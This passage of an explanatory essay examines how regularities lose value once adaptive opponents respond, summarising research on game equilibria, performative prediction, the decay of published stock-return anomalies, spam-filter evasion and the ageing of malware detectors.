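The equilibrium strategy comes from the payoffs, and a player can calculate it before anyone has played a round. Suppose two heads now pay the matcher $3 while the other payoffs stay the same. The matcher has to make both of the opponent's choices equally good, so

3p − (1 − p) = −p + (1 − p),

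which gives p = 1/3. The matcher should play heads less often now that heads pays more, and is then sure of an average gain of 33 cents a round. The old half-and-half strategy guarantees only zero, because the opponent can reply with tails every time. Records of the old game would not reveal this, however many rounds they covered.

Every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies has an equilibrium strategy. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi derive this classical result from regret bounds. If two low-regret learners play each other for long enough, their average strategies come close to equilibrium. A program that knows the rules can therefore learn by playing against itself, as leading poker and Go programs have done. The second premise fails for such a program, because it can become skilled without records of what past opponents did.

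### When the rules or payoffs are unknown

A player who does not know the payoffs cannot calculate an equilibrium strategy and would have to learn one from data. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, proved that data covering only equilibrium play are not enough. The data also have to cover what happens when either player alone departs from the equilibrium. For example, suppose that in all recorded games both players chose move A and drew. The records would be the same whether A is safe or the opponent has an untried reply that beats it every time. When there is no opponent, data that cover the best course of action can be enough to learn it.

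In markets and computer security, there is also no complete list of moves, because attackers and traders can invent new ones. These interactions often involve more than two parties or allow both sides to gain. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (2024) notes that games that aren't zero-sum have no single "value" that a player can secure in the same sense. A player can still work out the best result it can guarantee against the worst possible opponents, but that may be far below what it could achieve against real ones.

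Players can learn to play near an equilibrium by experimenting, even if they know only their own moves and see only their own losses. In a procedure described by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, each player keeps a strategy for a long period, occasionally tries other moves at random, and picks a new strategy at random if the trials suggest that another move would have done clearly better. In almost every game, the players then spend most of their time near an equilibrium, though they leave it from time to time and have to search again. The result assumes that everyone follows the procedure. An opponent who doesn't could exploit the experiments or the long periods in which a player keeps the same strategy.

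Players who reason about each other, like Holmes and Moriarty, face another obstacle. Each player's beliefs have to give some probability to the strategy the other will actually use, but that strategy depends on the other's beliefs about the first player. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) constructs strategies that solve this problem and converge to an approximate equilibrium even in an unknown game. The strategies are only "limit-computable", which means a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answer but may never be able to tell that they have settled. The construction proves that mutual learning can succeed in principle but leaves open how long a practical system would take.

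### Retraining on data that the model has changed

Many companies retrain a system on recent data when its performance drops, without modeling their opponents. They deploy the new version, and people respond to it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when this cycle converges.

Consider a navigation app that forecasts the extra delay on a road. If the app forecasts no delay, the actual delay averages μ = 10 minutes. A forecast of θ minutes changes the average to μ + εθ. When ε is negative, drivers avoid the road after hearing of a delay, and the forecast partly defeats itself. The developer retrains the model by setting the next forecast to the average delay under the current one:

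θ(next) = μ + εθ.

Starting from a forecast of 0, the first few versions are:

| Version | Forecast if ε = −0.5 | Forecast if ε = −1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | −5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| 4 | 6.25 | −16.25 |
| 5 | 6.88 | 34.38 |

A forecast θ equals the delay it produces when θ = μ/(1 − ε). With ε = −0.5, this value is 6.67, and each retraining halves the forecast's distance from it, so ten retrainings bring the forecast within 0.01. With ε = −1.5, a correct forecast also exists, at 4, but each retraining multiplies the distance from it by 1.5, so the forecasts swing further and further above and below it.

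Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version. They call the response ε-sensitive if changing the model's parameters by one unit shifts the distribution of the data by at most ε. (They measure the shift by the average distance that probability has to move.) Two further numbers describe the loss function, which scores the model's errors. Its slope must not change too abruptly when the model or the data change, and β is the limit on how fast it can change. It must also curve upwards everywhere by at least γ, so that it has a single clear minimum. Retraining then converges to a unique stable model if

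ε < γ/β.

For squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition becomes ε < 1, which matches the example. Here ε is the size of the response regardless of its sign. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

The theorem covers some opponents who act in their own interests. In one application, a bank scores loan applicants, who change the features they can, such as how many credit lines they have open, to look more creditworthy. If their response is mild enough, repeated retraining leads to a classifier that performs nearly as well as the best one the bank could have chosen if it had known exactly how applicants would respond.

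The diagonal argument can apply again when the outcome responds abruptly to the forecast. In another example from *Performative Prediction*, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least 1/2 and 1 whenever it is lower. Retraining produces the forecasts 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which are all wrong. No stable forecast exists, and the forecast with the smallest squared error is 1/2.

Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that retraining on data from earlier versions as well as the current one leads to a stable model in a broader class of problems than training on the current version's data alone. On the road with ε = −1.5, for example, if the developer trains each new version on equal amounts of data from the last two, the forecasts run 0, 10, 2.5, 0.6, 7.7, 3.8 and eventually settle at 4.

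A stable model is accurate about the world its predictions have helped to create, but as with the bets on the coin, accuracy alone does not bring a profit. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can always predict social events accurately in a certain statistical sense, however the predictions influence them. This answers Morgenstern's doubt about whether accurate social forecasts are possible. But Perdomo adds that such predictions are often undesirable. A 50% forecast for a fair coin, for example, is accurate but not very useful.

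The example with ε = −0.5 can also describe partial erosion. Suppose a trading pattern returns 10% a year when nobody expects it, and each percentage point that traders forecast attracts enough buying to remove half a point. The return then settles permanently at 6.67%, two-thirds of its original level.

This depends on an assumption, which Perdomo and colleagues state explicitly, that the same model always produces the same response. Opponents who keep learning violate it. If ε = −0.5 and they find new countermeasures that reduce μ by 1 between retrainings, the forecasts never settle, and each new version ends up about 0.67 too high. If the developer retrains twice as often while the opponents improve at the same speed, the error falls to about 0.33.

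## Markets: what happens to a trading pattern after it is published

Finance journals let us test the first premise on a large scale. Researchers have published hundreds of patterns that predicted which US shares would do better than others, and for most of them we know the publication date and the returns before and after it. If traders erode patterns by learning them, returns should fall after publication by more than luck in the original research can explain.

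### How a pattern loses its return

Suppose that when companies announce a certain kind of contract, their shares tend to climb from $100 to $104 over the next three months, because most investors are slow to notice the news. A fund discovers this and starts buying right after each announcement. Its orders push the price to $101 on the first day, which leaves a gain of $3 for anyone who buys next. The fund's success, or a research paper, then attracts imitators, and their orders raise the first-day price to $102.50. The shares still reach $104, but most of the rise now happens before a latecomer can buy.

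Crowding adds a risk that the first fund did not face. When many funds hold the same shares, one that needs cash can push the price down by selling, and the resulting losses may force others to sell too. If trading costs 50 cents a share and funds want another 50 cents for bearing the risk, they stop buying once the first-day price reaches $103. The last $1 remains visible in the price record because it only covers trading costs and risk, so no fund gains by competing for it.

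### Why some return should remain

Traders also have to recover what they spend on research. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, pointed out that if prices already reflected all information, nobody would pay to gather any. Prices would then reflect no information, and gathering it would become profitable again, so such a market has no equilibrium. They proposed a model with an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", in which prices reflect only part of what informed traders know.

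In the model, an asset pays θ + ε. Traders can learn θ at a cost c, but nobody can learn ε in advance. Uninformed traders try to infer θ from the price, but the supply of the asset also varies at random, so a high price can mean either good news or a small supply. Traders keep buying information until informed and uninformed traders are equally well off after the cost. As more traders become informed, the advantage of being informed shrinks, because their orders bring the price closer to what θ justifies and each of them has fewer uninformed traders to profit from.

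Grossman and Stiglitz solved the model exactly for normally distributed payoffs and a standard form of risk aversion. As long as some traders buy the information and others do not,

1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1)/n.

Here ρ² is the share of the variation in θ that the price reveals, a is the traders' risk aversion, and n is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε. If n is 1 and a × c is 0.05, the price reveals about 89% of the variation. If the information costs twice as much, the price reveals about 78%. The amount of noise in the supply does not appear in the formula because more noise makes information more profitable, so more traders buy it, and the price ends up as informative as before.

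Publication makes a pattern much cheaper to learn, so in this model prices should come to reflect more of it. But a trader who has read the paper still has to pay for data, staff and trading. The theory therefore implies that a published pattern will keep some of its return before costs, even though the typical trader who uses it does no better than others after costs. How much of the return remains has to be estimated from data.

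### Returns on 97 published predictors

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 characteristics that peer-reviewed studies had found to predict share returns, such as a company's size, its debt or the recent rise in its share price. For most of these characteristics, they formed a portfolio by buying the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and selling short the fifth with the lowest (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price). The portfolio's return is the return on the first group minus the return on the second.

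They divided each predictor's history into three periods. The original study's sample lasted 27 years on average, and publication followed almost five years after it ended. The records after publication, which run to 2013, cover another 13 years on average. The middle period matters most for separating the explanations, because the researchers had not used its data to find the pattern and most traders had not yet read the study. Each explanation of the original return, taken alone, implies a different course:

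| Explanation of the original return | Between sample and publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Luck in the sample | Falls to zero | Stays at zero |
| Payment for bearing risk | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Mispricing that readers of the study correct | Unchanged | Falls |

In the second row, publication makes no difference because investors with good reasons to avoid a risk will still avoid it after reading about it.

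The average portfolio returned 0.58% a month in the original samples. Returns were 26% lower between the end of the sample and publication, and 58% lower after publication, according to a regression that compares each predictor with its own earlier record. The simple averages for those two periods were 0.40% and 0.26% a month, or 31% and 55% lower. McLean and Pontiff could statistically reject both that returns disappeared and that they did not change, so none of the three explanations is enough by itself.

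With these declines, a pattern that returned 10% a year in its original sample would return 7.4% from then until publication and 4.2% afterwards. McLean and Pontiff attribute at most 2.6 of the 5.8 points lost to data mining. They treat that figure as a maximum because some traders learn about research from working papers, and their trading may have caused part of the early decline. They estimate that informed trading removed at least the other 3.2 points.

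That estimate assumes that nothing else lowered returns between the two later periods. But trading became cheaper and hedge funds grew, which could have weakened published and unpublished patterns alike. McLean and Pontiff therefore also measured each portfolio against the average of all portfolios in the same month. By this measure, the declines in the two periods were 31% and 53%. The decline is still large, but the additional drop after publication shrinks from 3.2 points to about 2.3.

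Neither luck nor an immediate response to publication explains the timing very well. If luck had produced the original returns, they should have dropped as soon as the sample ended, but they stayed about the same for the first 12 months. Monthly returns then fell by more than 0.2 percentage points and stayed near that lower level until two years after publication. The shortfall grew to about 0.4 points in the third and fourth years and returned to 0.2 in the fifth. Traders may need years to read a study and raise money to act on it, though McLean and Pontiff caution that estimates for such short periods are imprecise.

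### Signs that traders responded

Yudkowsky's story about the weekday effect in the Dow included no record of traders acting on it. McLean and Pontiff looked for such a record. After publication, the number of shares traded in the portfolios rose by about 19%, allowing for the general growth of trading. Short sellers also took positions that matched the predictors. In the original samples, the share of stock sold short was 0.14 percentage points higher among the companies with the worst predicted returns than among those with the best. After publication, the gap grew to about 0.46 points.

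The gap existed before publication, so some traders may already have known about the patterns. Or they may have taken the same positions without knowing about them. A short seller who studies companies one at a time might bet against those with doubtful accounts and avoid betting against those with cheap shares, as a trader following several of the predictors would.

Published patterns also kept more of their return in shares that were expensive to trade or risky to hold, such as those of small companies, as one would expect if costs stop traders from fully correcting prices. The returns after publication are the better evidence for this. A portfolio of volatile shares needs a higher average return to pass a significance test, so luck alone could produce high returns for such portfolios in the original samples, but not in the later data.

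Predictors with higher original returns lost more after publication. A predictor that had returned 0.4 points a month more than average lost about 0.2 points more than average. This finding is harder to interpret, because traders would naturally pursue the most profitable patterns first, but the highest returns are also the most likely to include some luck.

McLean and Pontiff also examined how closely the portfolios moved together. Before publication, a portfolio tended to gain about 0.75% when the average unpublished portfolio gained 1%, and it hardly moved with the published ones. After publication, it tended to gain less than 0.1% when the average unpublished portfolio gained 1%, and about 0.64% when the average published one did. This change may reflect crowding. They suggest that the same funds began to trade all the published patterns, so money flowing in or out of those funds moved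 the portfolios together.

### Looking for the patterns in older data

If traders eroded a pattern after its discovery, it should have been at least as strong before the original sample as during it. Linnainmaa and Roberts (2018), in *The History of the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, tested this for patterns based on company accounts. They supplemented the usual databases with figures from Moody's manuals, printed directories that go back to 1918. This let them follow 36 patterns from as early as 1926 to 2016.

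Linnainmaa and Roberts compared the returns of 36 trading patterns before, during and after the periods in which they were first studied. The average pattern returned 0.29% a month in its original sample, 0.08% before it and 0.09% after it. Average returns were significantly positive for 28 patterns in the original sample, but for only eight in the earlier period. Publication cannot explain the low earlier returns, because the studies did not yet exist. Trading was also almost twice as expensive in the 1920s as in the 1960s, so any mispricing should have been harder to correct. Linnainmaa and Roberts conclude that most of these patterns are probably products of data mining.

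Mispricing could still explain the results if it began only when investors' tastes changed, perhaps in the 1960s. To check this, Linnainmaa and Roberts looked at the years from 1963, when the main accounting database became largely reliable, to the start of each study's sample. Returns in those years were about half as high as in the samples. Because the samples start at different dates, this explanation would require investors' tastes to have changed many times, each time in a way that suited a later study's sample.

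They also showed that the correlation evidence for crowding is weak. When they repeated the test using the period before the original sample instead of the period after it, they found almost the same shift. Outside its original sample, each portfolio moved mainly with other portfolios that were outside theirs, even though nobody could yet have read the studies. Their explanation is statistical. If all the patterns share some common influence, an average of many portfolios measures it better than an average of two or three. When a pattern is outside its sample, most of the others usually are too, so it appears more closely related to that larger group.

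Davies (2017), in a discussion of *The History of the Cross Section of Stock Returns*, questioned whether the older data show an absence of patterns, noting that the early records cover only 345 firms in 1925 and 721 by 1960, probably most of them large. Many patterns are weaker among large firms, so the choice of companies could explain part of the difference. Linnainmaa and Roberts respond to the concern about the small number of firms by pointing out that the earlier period is typically longer than the original sample, at 37 years for most patterns. They also found no reliable return among either small or large firms for two prominent patterns, based on profitability and investment.

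Older data for other patterns lead to a different conclusion. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns before CRSP*, Baltussen, van Vliet and van Vliet (2023) studied US shares from 1866 to 1926. Value (buying shares that are cheap relative to measures such as dividends), momentum, low risk and seasonal patterns all earned sizeable returns, while the effects of company size and price reversals were weak. On average, returns were not much lower than in later data from before traders could exploit published research. These patterns are among the best known in finance and have survived decades of scrutiny, so luck probably explains less of their returns than it does for a broad collection of accounting patterns. Linnainmaa and Roberts themselves regard momentum and short-term price reversals as robust.

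Some accounting patterns also changed in ways that suggest drift. Patterns based on inventories and spending on equipment worked before the original sample periods but not after them, while patterns based on sales and earnings worked after but not before. Linnainmaa and Roberts connect this with the economy's shift from factories to intangible assets such as software and research, which made spending on equipment less informative about a company's prospects.

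### Markets outside the United States

Foreign markets offer another way to separate luck from erosion, because most of the original researchers found their patterns in US data. Jacobs and Müller (2018), in *Anomalies across the globe*, tracked 241 patterns in the United States and 38 other markets between 1980 and 2015. They divided each pattern's history at the same dates as McLean and Pontiff. The average monthly returns, with each share given equal weight, were:

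| Period | United States | Other markets |
|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 0.74% | 0.37% to 0.48% |
| Between sample and publication | 0.47% | 0.44% to 0.60% |
| After publication | 0.29% | 0.42% to 0.56% |

The ranges cover different groups of countries and different ways of averaging them. In regressions, the US decline after publication was 62%, close to McLean and Pontiff's figure. None of the 38 other markets had a reliable decline.

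Trading patterns first found in US data earned about two-thirds of their original US return in the major foreign markets, even in the years after the original samples ended. Patterns that were pure luck in the US data should earn nothing abroad, so Jacobs and Müller take this as evidence that the average pattern is real and that luck accounts for at most about a third of the original return.

Jacobs and Müller also argue that traders, rather than the end of a lucky run, caused the early US decline, since foreign returns did not fall at the same time. This argument is weaker, because if researchers had selected patterns that happened to do well in America, luck would have raised only the US returns, and only those would have had to fall when the sample ended. Jacobs and Müller acknowledge that data mining might explain why US returns were higher than foreign ones in the original samples.

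The further US decline after publication is better evidence of erosion. Any part of the original return that was due to luck should have disappeared before publication, and a worldwide change in trading should have affected other countries too. In the regressions, this second decline is 24% of the original return, or 2.4 points out of 10. It is nearly the same, 2.3 points, when McLean and Pontiff remove influences that affected all predictors in the same month.

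The studies were available everywhere, so traders probably left the foreign patterns alone because the third condition for erosion, that agents are able to respond, was not fully met. Many countries restrict short selling, and traders may also face currency risk, poorer data or rules on what a fund can hold. Jacobs and Müller estimate that the change in monthly returns after publication was about 0.15 percentage points more negative in countries where short selling was feasible.

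A narrower comparison covered only large companies, whose shares are easier to trade, and only patterns with similarly high original returns in the US and abroad. After publication, returns fell by 76% to 82% in the US and by 25% to 38% abroad, though most of the foreign estimates are too imprecise to rule out no decline. Ease of trading seems to explain part of the difference between countries, and barriers to investing across borders may explain some of the rest.

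### Cheaper trading as a separate cause

A change within the United States could also have caused a decline there and nowhere else. In 2001 US exchanges finished switching from quoting share prices in fractions of a dollar to quoting them in cents, which allowed smaller gaps between buying and selling prices. LeCompte's *Why Stock Anomaly Returns Fade* summarises a 2024 paper by Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues on 204 patterns. That paper associates 61% of the decline in the patterns' returns with improvements in liquidity (how cheaply and easily people can trade), especially the switch to cents, and finds that publication played a smaller part.

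The two causes are hard to separate because their dates coincide. The average publication year in McLean and Pontiff's collection is 2000, so the switch came just as many of the patterns entered their third period. Comparing predictors within the same month helps, because cheaper trading should benefit users of unpublished patterns too, but it does not fully separate the causes if trading costs fell more for the shares in the published patterns.

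Even if cheaper trading caused most of the decline, opponents may still have eroded the pattern by trading on it. Suppose traders have known for years about a mispricing worth 50 cents a share, but exploiting it costs 60 cents. When the cost falls to 20 cents, they start buying and leave only about 20 cents of mispricing. If this is what happened, publication dates would be a poor guide to when erosion begins.

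Publication dates are ambiguous in another way. In *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021) measured the fall in each strategy's Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of its returns. The year of publication alone explained 30% of the differences in this fall between strategies. They note that this fits both main explanations. More money may have been waiting to copy recent studies, but recent researchers could also test more patterns and were therefore more likely to publish ones that had appeared by chance.

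### Measuring a return while it disappears

When traders erode a pattern, the return that a researcher measures can temporarily rise. Suppose a group of shares is priced 10% too low and would normally earn an extra 2% a year for five years as the gap closed. After one year, traders learn of the pattern and buy until the gap is gone, so anyone who already holds the shares gains the remaining 8% at once. A researcher who averages the two years finds an extra return of 5% a year and may think the pattern has become stronger, although its future extra return is now zero.

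Pénasse argues in *Understanding Alpha Decay* (2022) that when a market pattern's expected alpha falls, prices tend to rise, and researchers can mistake the resulting gains for evidence that the pattern will last. The usual statistical methods cannot allow for this because they assume that a pattern's expected return stays constant. The University of Luxembourg's *Understanding Alpha Decay with Prof. Julien Pénasse* (2022) contrasts this textbook approach with the familiar warning that past performance does not guarantee future results.

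This makes McLean and Pontiff's figures harder to interpret. If buyers were still bidding up prices in the first years after publication, the returns measured in those years include some one-off gains, and new investors were left with a lower return than the figures show. The problem should be greatest for patterns that select the same shares year after year, because new buyers raise the price of shares that earlier buyers already hold. McLean and Pontiff found that returns on these patterns fell less after publication, but the difference was not statistically significant.

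Investors who relied on the old record to decide how much to buy would have had an average alpha after publication that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. *Out of Sample Alphas* (February 2025) reports this result for 177 published patterns, with data up to 2023. It compares alphas by their t-statistics, which divide an estimate by its standard error and usually have to exceed about 2 to count as significant. By the ordinary method, the average alpha was lower after publication than before but still highly significant, with a t-statistic of 9.43. However, that method uses the later returns to calculate the alpha. When the study combined the pattern with the market in the proportions that would have been best before publication, and applied those proportions to later returns, the t-statistic was only 0.38.

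A pattern can keep some of its return and still be worthless to an investor who doesn't reduce the position, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose the investor subtracts a penalty for risk that grows with the square of the position and is 5 points a year for one unit. If the pattern returns 10 points per unit, the best position is one unit, with a net benefit of 5. If the return falls to 4.2 and the investor still holds one unit, the net benefit is 4.2 − 5, or −0.8, which is worse than holding nothing. Cutting the position to 0.42 units would give a return of 1.76 and a risk penalty of 0.88, for a net benefit of 0.88. In this example, the old position is worse than none whenever the return falls by more than half.

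A frozen model that learned position sizes from old returns could take positions that are too large. It could then lose money even though the pattern still predicted the right direction, and a smaller position would correct the error.

### How much of the decline is erosion

A 10% pattern lost 5.8 points on average, and estimates of how much of that loss traders caused range from almost none to nearly all. If Linnainmaa and Roberts are right, accounting patterns were hardly stronger before their discovery than after it, so traders had little to erode. Jacobs and Müller argue that traders also caused the early US decline, in which case traders may have removed most of the 5.8 points. A middle estimate of 2 to 3 points is based on the further decline after publication, which appears in both large collections but not reliably abroad.

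The first premise therefore partly holds for published patterns in the US stock market. Informed trading probably weakened many of them, though individual cases vary widely. McLean and Pontiff cite earlier work that found higher returns on momentum after its publication in 1993, while index funds based on company size and value earned no alpha after researchers published those effects. Where trading is difficult, a pattern can stay nearly as strong for years after publication.

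Published patterns may also be unrepresentative. Researchers who find a profitable pattern can trade on it and keep it secret, and journals mainly accept patterns that were strong in past data. We therefore cannot use the averages to determine how fast a secret pattern would erode. It might last longer because fewer people know about it, or disappear sooner if its owner trades heavily enough to move prices.

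## Security: detectors and exploits that lose their value once the other side responds

Computer security offers some of the clearest cases of adaptive opponents because the adaptation is deliberate. Spammers study a spam filter in order to get past it, whereas traders usually weaken a pattern as a side effect of making money from it. Attackers rely on regularities too, so either side can benefit when a pattern stops holding.

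### A spam filter and a spammer

A common type of spam filter, naive Bayes, gives each word a weight that reflects how much more often the word appears in spam than in legitimate email. In this invented example, the weight is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two shares, so each extra point doubles the odds that an email is spam:

| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate email containing it | Weight |
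|---|---|---|---|
| prize | 16% | 1% | +4 |
| free | 32% | 4% | +3 |
| thanks | 10% | 20% | −1 |
| regards | 5% | 20% | −2 |
| meeting | 2% | 16% | −3 |

The filter adds up the weights of the words in an email and blocks it if the total is above 2. If spam and legitimate email are equally common, a total of 2 means the email is four times as likely to be spam as not. The threshold is above zero because losing a legitimate email does more harm than receiving spam.

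A spam filter gives an email that offers a free prize a score of 7. The spammer needs the words "free" and "prize" to sell the product, but can add others. The easiest way past the filter is to add "meeting" and "regards", which lowers the score to 2 and lets the email through.

Other spammers do the same, and the filter's owner retrains it on recent email. Suppose "meeting" now appears in 64% of spam and "regards" in 40%. Their weights rise to +2 and +1, so the disguised email scores 10 and the filter blocks it. But the two words no longer help the filter recognize legitimate email, and it now also blocks a legitimate email that contains both words and scores 3.

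*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described this contest as a game. The spammer loses something with each change to an email and gains if the email gets through, so the best move is to cross the threshold with the smallest total loss, provided that the loss is smaller than the gain. A filter can be designed to anticipate this. For each incoming email, it works out which original spam emails the spammer would have turned into this one, and includes their probabilities when it calculates how likely a spammer is to send it. In the example, "free prize meeting regards" is the disguise for "free prize" that loses the spammer the least, so the filter treats a spammer as at least as likely to send the disguised version as to have written the original.

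Dalvi and colleagues tested this filter on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam emails. The spammer could add up to 20 words to each email or replace up to 20 words with synonyms. The number of spam emails that got through, out of 481, was:

| Spammer's method | Ordinary filter | Filter that anticipates the method |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | not tested |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
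| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

When the spammer added words, the filter that anticipated this blocked no legitimate messages, while the ordinary filter blocked two. An email that looks slightly suspicious but isn't disguised is probably legitimate, because a spammer would have disguised it.

These results depend on what each side knows about the other. The spammer is assumed to know every weight in the ordinary filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, call this assumption unrealistic and study an attacker who has to work out how the filter behaves. The anticipating filter has an even greater advantage, since it is given the spammer's costs while the spammer still believes the filter is an ordinary one.

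Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds, with the spammer learning from the filter's latest decisions. When the spammer could only add words, the game never stabilized. The spammer added the words that looked most innocent, the filter learned to distrust them, and the spammer dropped them. The words then looked innocent again, so the spammer returned to them. The filter's performance alternated between two levels, like the forecasts that switch between 1 and 0 when an outcome reacts abruptly to them.

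In principle, the filter could escape this cycle by using an equilibrium strategy. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one exists in a simplified version of the game, but computing it requires exact probabilities for every possible email. The number of possible filters is also enormous. With only five words, each present or absent, there are 32 kinds of email and about 4.3 billion ways to divide them into spam and legitimate mail.

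A filter that keeps up with drift does not solve the problem either. Dalvi and colleagues point out that methods built for drift account for data that change over time, but not for changes that depend on the filter. They imitated ordinary drift by training a filter on the linguistics list and testing it on a different collection, whose legitimate emails were about conferences and jobs. In this small experiment, the filter did only marginally worse than one trained on the new collection, whereas a spammer who knew the filter defeated it completely.

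### How malware detectors age

For years, researchers tested malware detectors by randomly splitting a collection of programs into a training set and a test set, which hid how the detectors got worse over time. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, so a random split lets a detector train on relatives of almost everything in the test set. Some of those relatives appeared after the test programs did, so a detector in use when the test programs first appeared could not have trained on them.

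In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured how much worse malware detectors perform when tested on apps newer than those they were trained on. They used 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about a tenth of them malicious. They scored detectors by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged apps that are malware) with recall (the share of malware that the detector flags) and equals 1 for a perfect detector. When they split the apps into training and test sets at random, two well-known detectors scored 0.91 and 0.83. When they trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. In that test, the first detector caught about half of the malware and the second about a fifth.

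Regular retraining recovered part of the loss. Each month, Pendlebury and colleagues added the correct labels for the 1% of new apps with the least certain classifications. This raised the first detector's average F1 from 0.58 to 0.71 with only 709 labels over two years. Labelling 10% of the apps raised the score to 0.80, and labelling all 71,988 raised it only to 0.82. The second detector reached 0.68 with every app labelled.

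Later work has qualified these results without overturning them. The extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2026) found that the measured performance of Android detectors varies even among studies that keep the data in time order and use realistic shares of malware. Chow and colleagues trace the differences to five overlooked factors in how researchers assemble the data, so the exact scores of individual detectors deserve some caution.

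Recent tests cover much longer periods. Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, trained six kinds of detector on Android apps from 2013 and tested them on apps up to 2025. For detectors that examine an app's code and declared permissions without running it, the results were as follows, with both measures on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Test period | F1 | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 88 to 92 | 97 to 98 |
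| 2016–2017 | 39 to 44 | 68 to 85 |
| 2018–2025 | 28 to 36 | 80 to 85 |

The ranking score is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen malicious app a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give a score of 50. In the final period, the detectors still ranked most such pairs correctly, although their F1 had collapsed. Part of their failure may therefore come from an outdated alarm threshold, and recalibration could correct some of it. This resembles the frozen trading model that predicts the right direction but takes positions of the wrong size. The results also varied widely between years, which the averages don't show.

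Kamol and colleagues also tested updating the detectors. One method that received correct labels for 400 new apps a month scored about 96 in 2014, 87 in 2016–2017 and 71 in 2018–2025. The monthly labels slowed the decline but did not stop it.

A detector can also last longer if it relies on something that changes more slowly. In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) compared two approaches on Windows programs from 2019 and 2020. The first, a standard detector, examined the file, including its size, headers and how often each byte value occurred. For the second, they ran each program in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records what the program does, and had a language model write rules that describe malicious behaviour. The model wrote 13,998 rules from the first month's malware, and the researchers kept the 8,648 that worked properly and raised no false alarms on that month's 7,006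 harmless programs.

The standard detector's F1 fell from 0.975 to 0.91 within a year. Trident, which combines that detector with the rules and the language model's verdicts, still scored 0.975 at the end of the year without retraining. Saul and colleagues suggest that malware authors can easily change how a file looks but find it harder to change what the program has to do.

Their language model was trained on text up to January 2025, which may have included information about malware from 2019 and 2020. This could have inflated the results, a problem called look-ahead bias. To check for it, Saul and colleagues used a newer version of the model, with the same cutoff, to write rules from 4,307 malicious programs that first appeared in 2026. The rules caught 93.9% of 589 others from the same year, close to the original rules' 94.2%. This makes it unlikely that the model had simply memorised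 the older malware. However, it does not test how the rules age, because the programs used to write and test them came from the same few months.

### Evasion or ordinary drift

Malware changes for several reasons, but only attempts to evade detectors count as erosion. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) cites a classification that separates these attempts from two ordinary causes of change. Malware authors fix bugs and add functions, and new compilers and software libraries alter the finished programs.

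Developers of harmless apps have little reason to respond to malware detectors, yet Kamol and colleagues found that these apps changed more between 2013 and 2025 than malicious ones did. The difference was largest in how the parts of an app call one another, and the researchers think new programming tools and development habits are the likely reason. Ordinary drift on Android is therefore large enough to worsen a detector's performance by itself.

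If a detector and its threshold stay fixed, changes in harmless apps can raise its rate of false alarms but cannot make it miss more malware. In the time-ordered tests by Pendlebury and colleagues, the first detector missed 3,851 malicious apps and wrongly flagged 965 harmless ones. Changes in malware therefore probably caused most of the decline in its performance, though some of those changes may have been routine updates.

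In Saul and colleagues' data, the standard detector missed about 5% of malware in October 2019 and about 17% in September 2020. New malware families became more common during the year, but about 10 of the 12 added percentage points came from families the detector had trained on, whose programs had changed enough to escape it. The behaviour rules, with the language model deciding uncertain cases, consistently missed between 3% and 7% of known families. The programs had apparently changed in form but still did much the same things, which fits evasion but could also result from routine updates.

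Saul and colleagues cite more direct evidence that evasion happens, from research on VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus products and displays the results. Malware developers often upload early versions of their programs, study the results and revise the programs until no product detects them. VirusTotal therefore makes the first condition for erosion, that opponents can observe the regularity, very easy to meet.

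In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) assembled a collection of 3.2 million files, including 6,315 malicious files that all of the roughly 70 products on VirusTotal initially missed. According to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), a detector trained on the collection's first 52 weeks caught 94.48% of ordinary malware from the following 12 weeks, with false alarms on 1% of harmless files. It caught substantially less of the evasive malware that the products had missed. The age of the files does not easily explain this gap, because the evasive files came from all 64 weeks, including the training period. Because Joyce and colleagues selected these files for having evaded other products, they show how badly a detector can do against successful evasion but not how common such evasion is.

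Evasion and drift both make detectors less effective over time, but researchers cannot reliably tell from the available data how much each contributes. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) describes the interaction between evasion and drift as insufficiently characterised. Researchers could get closer to an answer by comparing features that widely used detectors rely on with similar features that those detectors ignore. If evasion drives the decline, the features in use should lose their value faster. Goodhart used the same logic when he compared targeted and untargeted measures of the money supply.

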